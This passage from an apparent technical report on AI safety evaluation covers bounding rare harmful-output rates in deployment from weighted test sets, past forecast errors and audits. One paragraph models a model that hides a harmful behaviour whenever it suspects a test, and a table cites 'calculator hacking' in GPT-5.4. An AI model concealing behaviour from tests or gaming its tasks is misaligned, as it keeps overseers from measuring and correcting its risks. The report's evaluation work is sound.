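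The effect depends on how much severity varies between replies to the same input. The table shows three versions of the running example, all with correct input weights and the same estimate at ζ = 0. In the first, the input text determines the severity. In the second, severity is an input factor times a reply factor. The input factor is 1 for half the inputs and exceeds a for a share 1/a² of the other half. The reply factor exceeds r with probability 1/r⁴. In the third, severity has the same distribution for every input.

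| ζ | Input determines severity | Both matter | Only the reply matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100 | 95 | 40 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 108 | 464 |
| 1 | 100 | 122 | 10,000 |

In the middle version, the most severe cases come mainly from dangerous inputs, so even a large change in behaviour has a modest effect. The developer can learn which column is closest by sampling many replies to each test input and comparing the variation within inputs with the variation between them.

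A tilt can't represent harm that never occurs in tests, so every value of ζ would miss a behaviour that a model hid completely whenever it suspected a test. The developer can add a separate component for such behaviour. Suppose the model behaves as in the running example in 99% of deployment cases, and in the other 1% severity follows the heavier test distribution. The one-in-ten-thousand quantile rises from 100 to about 161, and the one-in-a-million quantile from 1,000 to about 10,100. The size and severity of this hidden component are guesses, but the calculation shows that a rare behaviour can dominate an extreme quantile even when it has a much smaller effect on a less extreme one.

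### Setting the range from past releases

A developer who forecasts harm before each release and measures it afterwards can use past forecast errors to choose Γ. Williams and colleagues published forecast and actual rates for nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. The actual rates ranged from about 1 to 110 per 100,000 replies, which makes many of these behaviours as rare as the tail events of interest.

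Of the 27 forecasts, 21 were within a factor of 2 of the actual rate, and the largest error was a factor of 4.0. All six errors above a factor of 2 were underestimates, which is a reason to extend the range further above the forecast than below it. The previous model's rate, used in place of a forecast, would have been off by more than a factor of 2 in eight cases. In the worst case, the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A developer who reuses a deployment sample scored on an older model therefore needs a wider range.

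The next table turns several measured errors into upper limits for a one-in-ten-thousand quantile estimated at 100.

| Past error used as Γ | Γ | Upper limit, tail index 1/2 | Upper limit, tail index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error of deployment simulation | 1.5 | 122 | 150 |
| Largest GPT-5.4 error from changed prefixes alone | 2.5 | 158 | 250 |
| Largest of the 27 content forecasts | 4.0 | 200 | 400 |
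| Limit for 95% of forecasts from public chats | 11 | 330 | 1,100 |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 | 21 | 458 | 2,100 |

The value for public chats comes from Sheahan and Carroll, whose forecasts used conversations two to three years old. The right row depends on how the developer built the test and deployment samples. A simulation that faithfully reproduces the product might justify 2.5, while an outside evaluator with public data would need at least 11.

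Ranking past errors gives a rule for choosing among them. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank when added to 20 comparable past errors, it will exceed the largest of them with probability 1/21, or about 5%. Applied to the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, this rule gives Γ = 21. But the categories are not independent draws, because a single fault in the simulation software caused many of the large errors. Fixing that fault should make future errors smaller, and a new fault could make them larger. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new tools or abilities.

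Developers with only one release can hold out categories instead. They fit the tilt without the scored deployment cases from one category, such as fraud. They then predict how many cases in that category exceed a moderate severity and compare the prediction with the actual count. They repeat this for every category and use the errors to choose Γ or a range of slopes. The held-out categories have to resemble the harm of concern. A range based on ordinary chat would have been much too narrow for the agent-related categories that Sheahan and Carroll studied.

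Either check can still miss an error about the largest harms, because those make up little of a category's rate.

### What a scored audit can rule out

The most direct check is an audit, in which the developer scores a random sample of deployment cases and compares the number above each severity level with the number the weighted test set predicts. In the running example, suppose the audit has 2,000 cases and its counts match the predictions as closely as possible.

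| Severity | Predicted number above it | Observed number | Largest Γ compatible with the count (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 15 |

The last column divides the upper confidence limit for the expected count by the predicted count. At severity 10, the audit shows the true rate is at most about 1.5 times the estimate. At severity 100, it can't rule out a rate 15 times the estimate, which would put the one-in-ten-thousand quantile at about 390. Using the ratio from severity 10 for the whole tail would give an upper limit of 122, but this assumes the weights are as accurate at severity 100 as at severity 10.

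Looking for unknown kinds of harm takes even more data. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to search for new types of misbehaviour. They calculated that they could expect to find only types that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies. That calculation assumes that there are at most ten new types and that the audit catches every type with at least ten examples in the sample.

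To support Γ = 2 at severity 100, the developer would need about six deployment cases above that severity, which would mean auditing about 60,000 cases. An audit of about 30,000 cases is enough for the order-statistic bound to give a finite upper limit on the one-in-ten-thousand quantile, without any test set or assumption about the shift.
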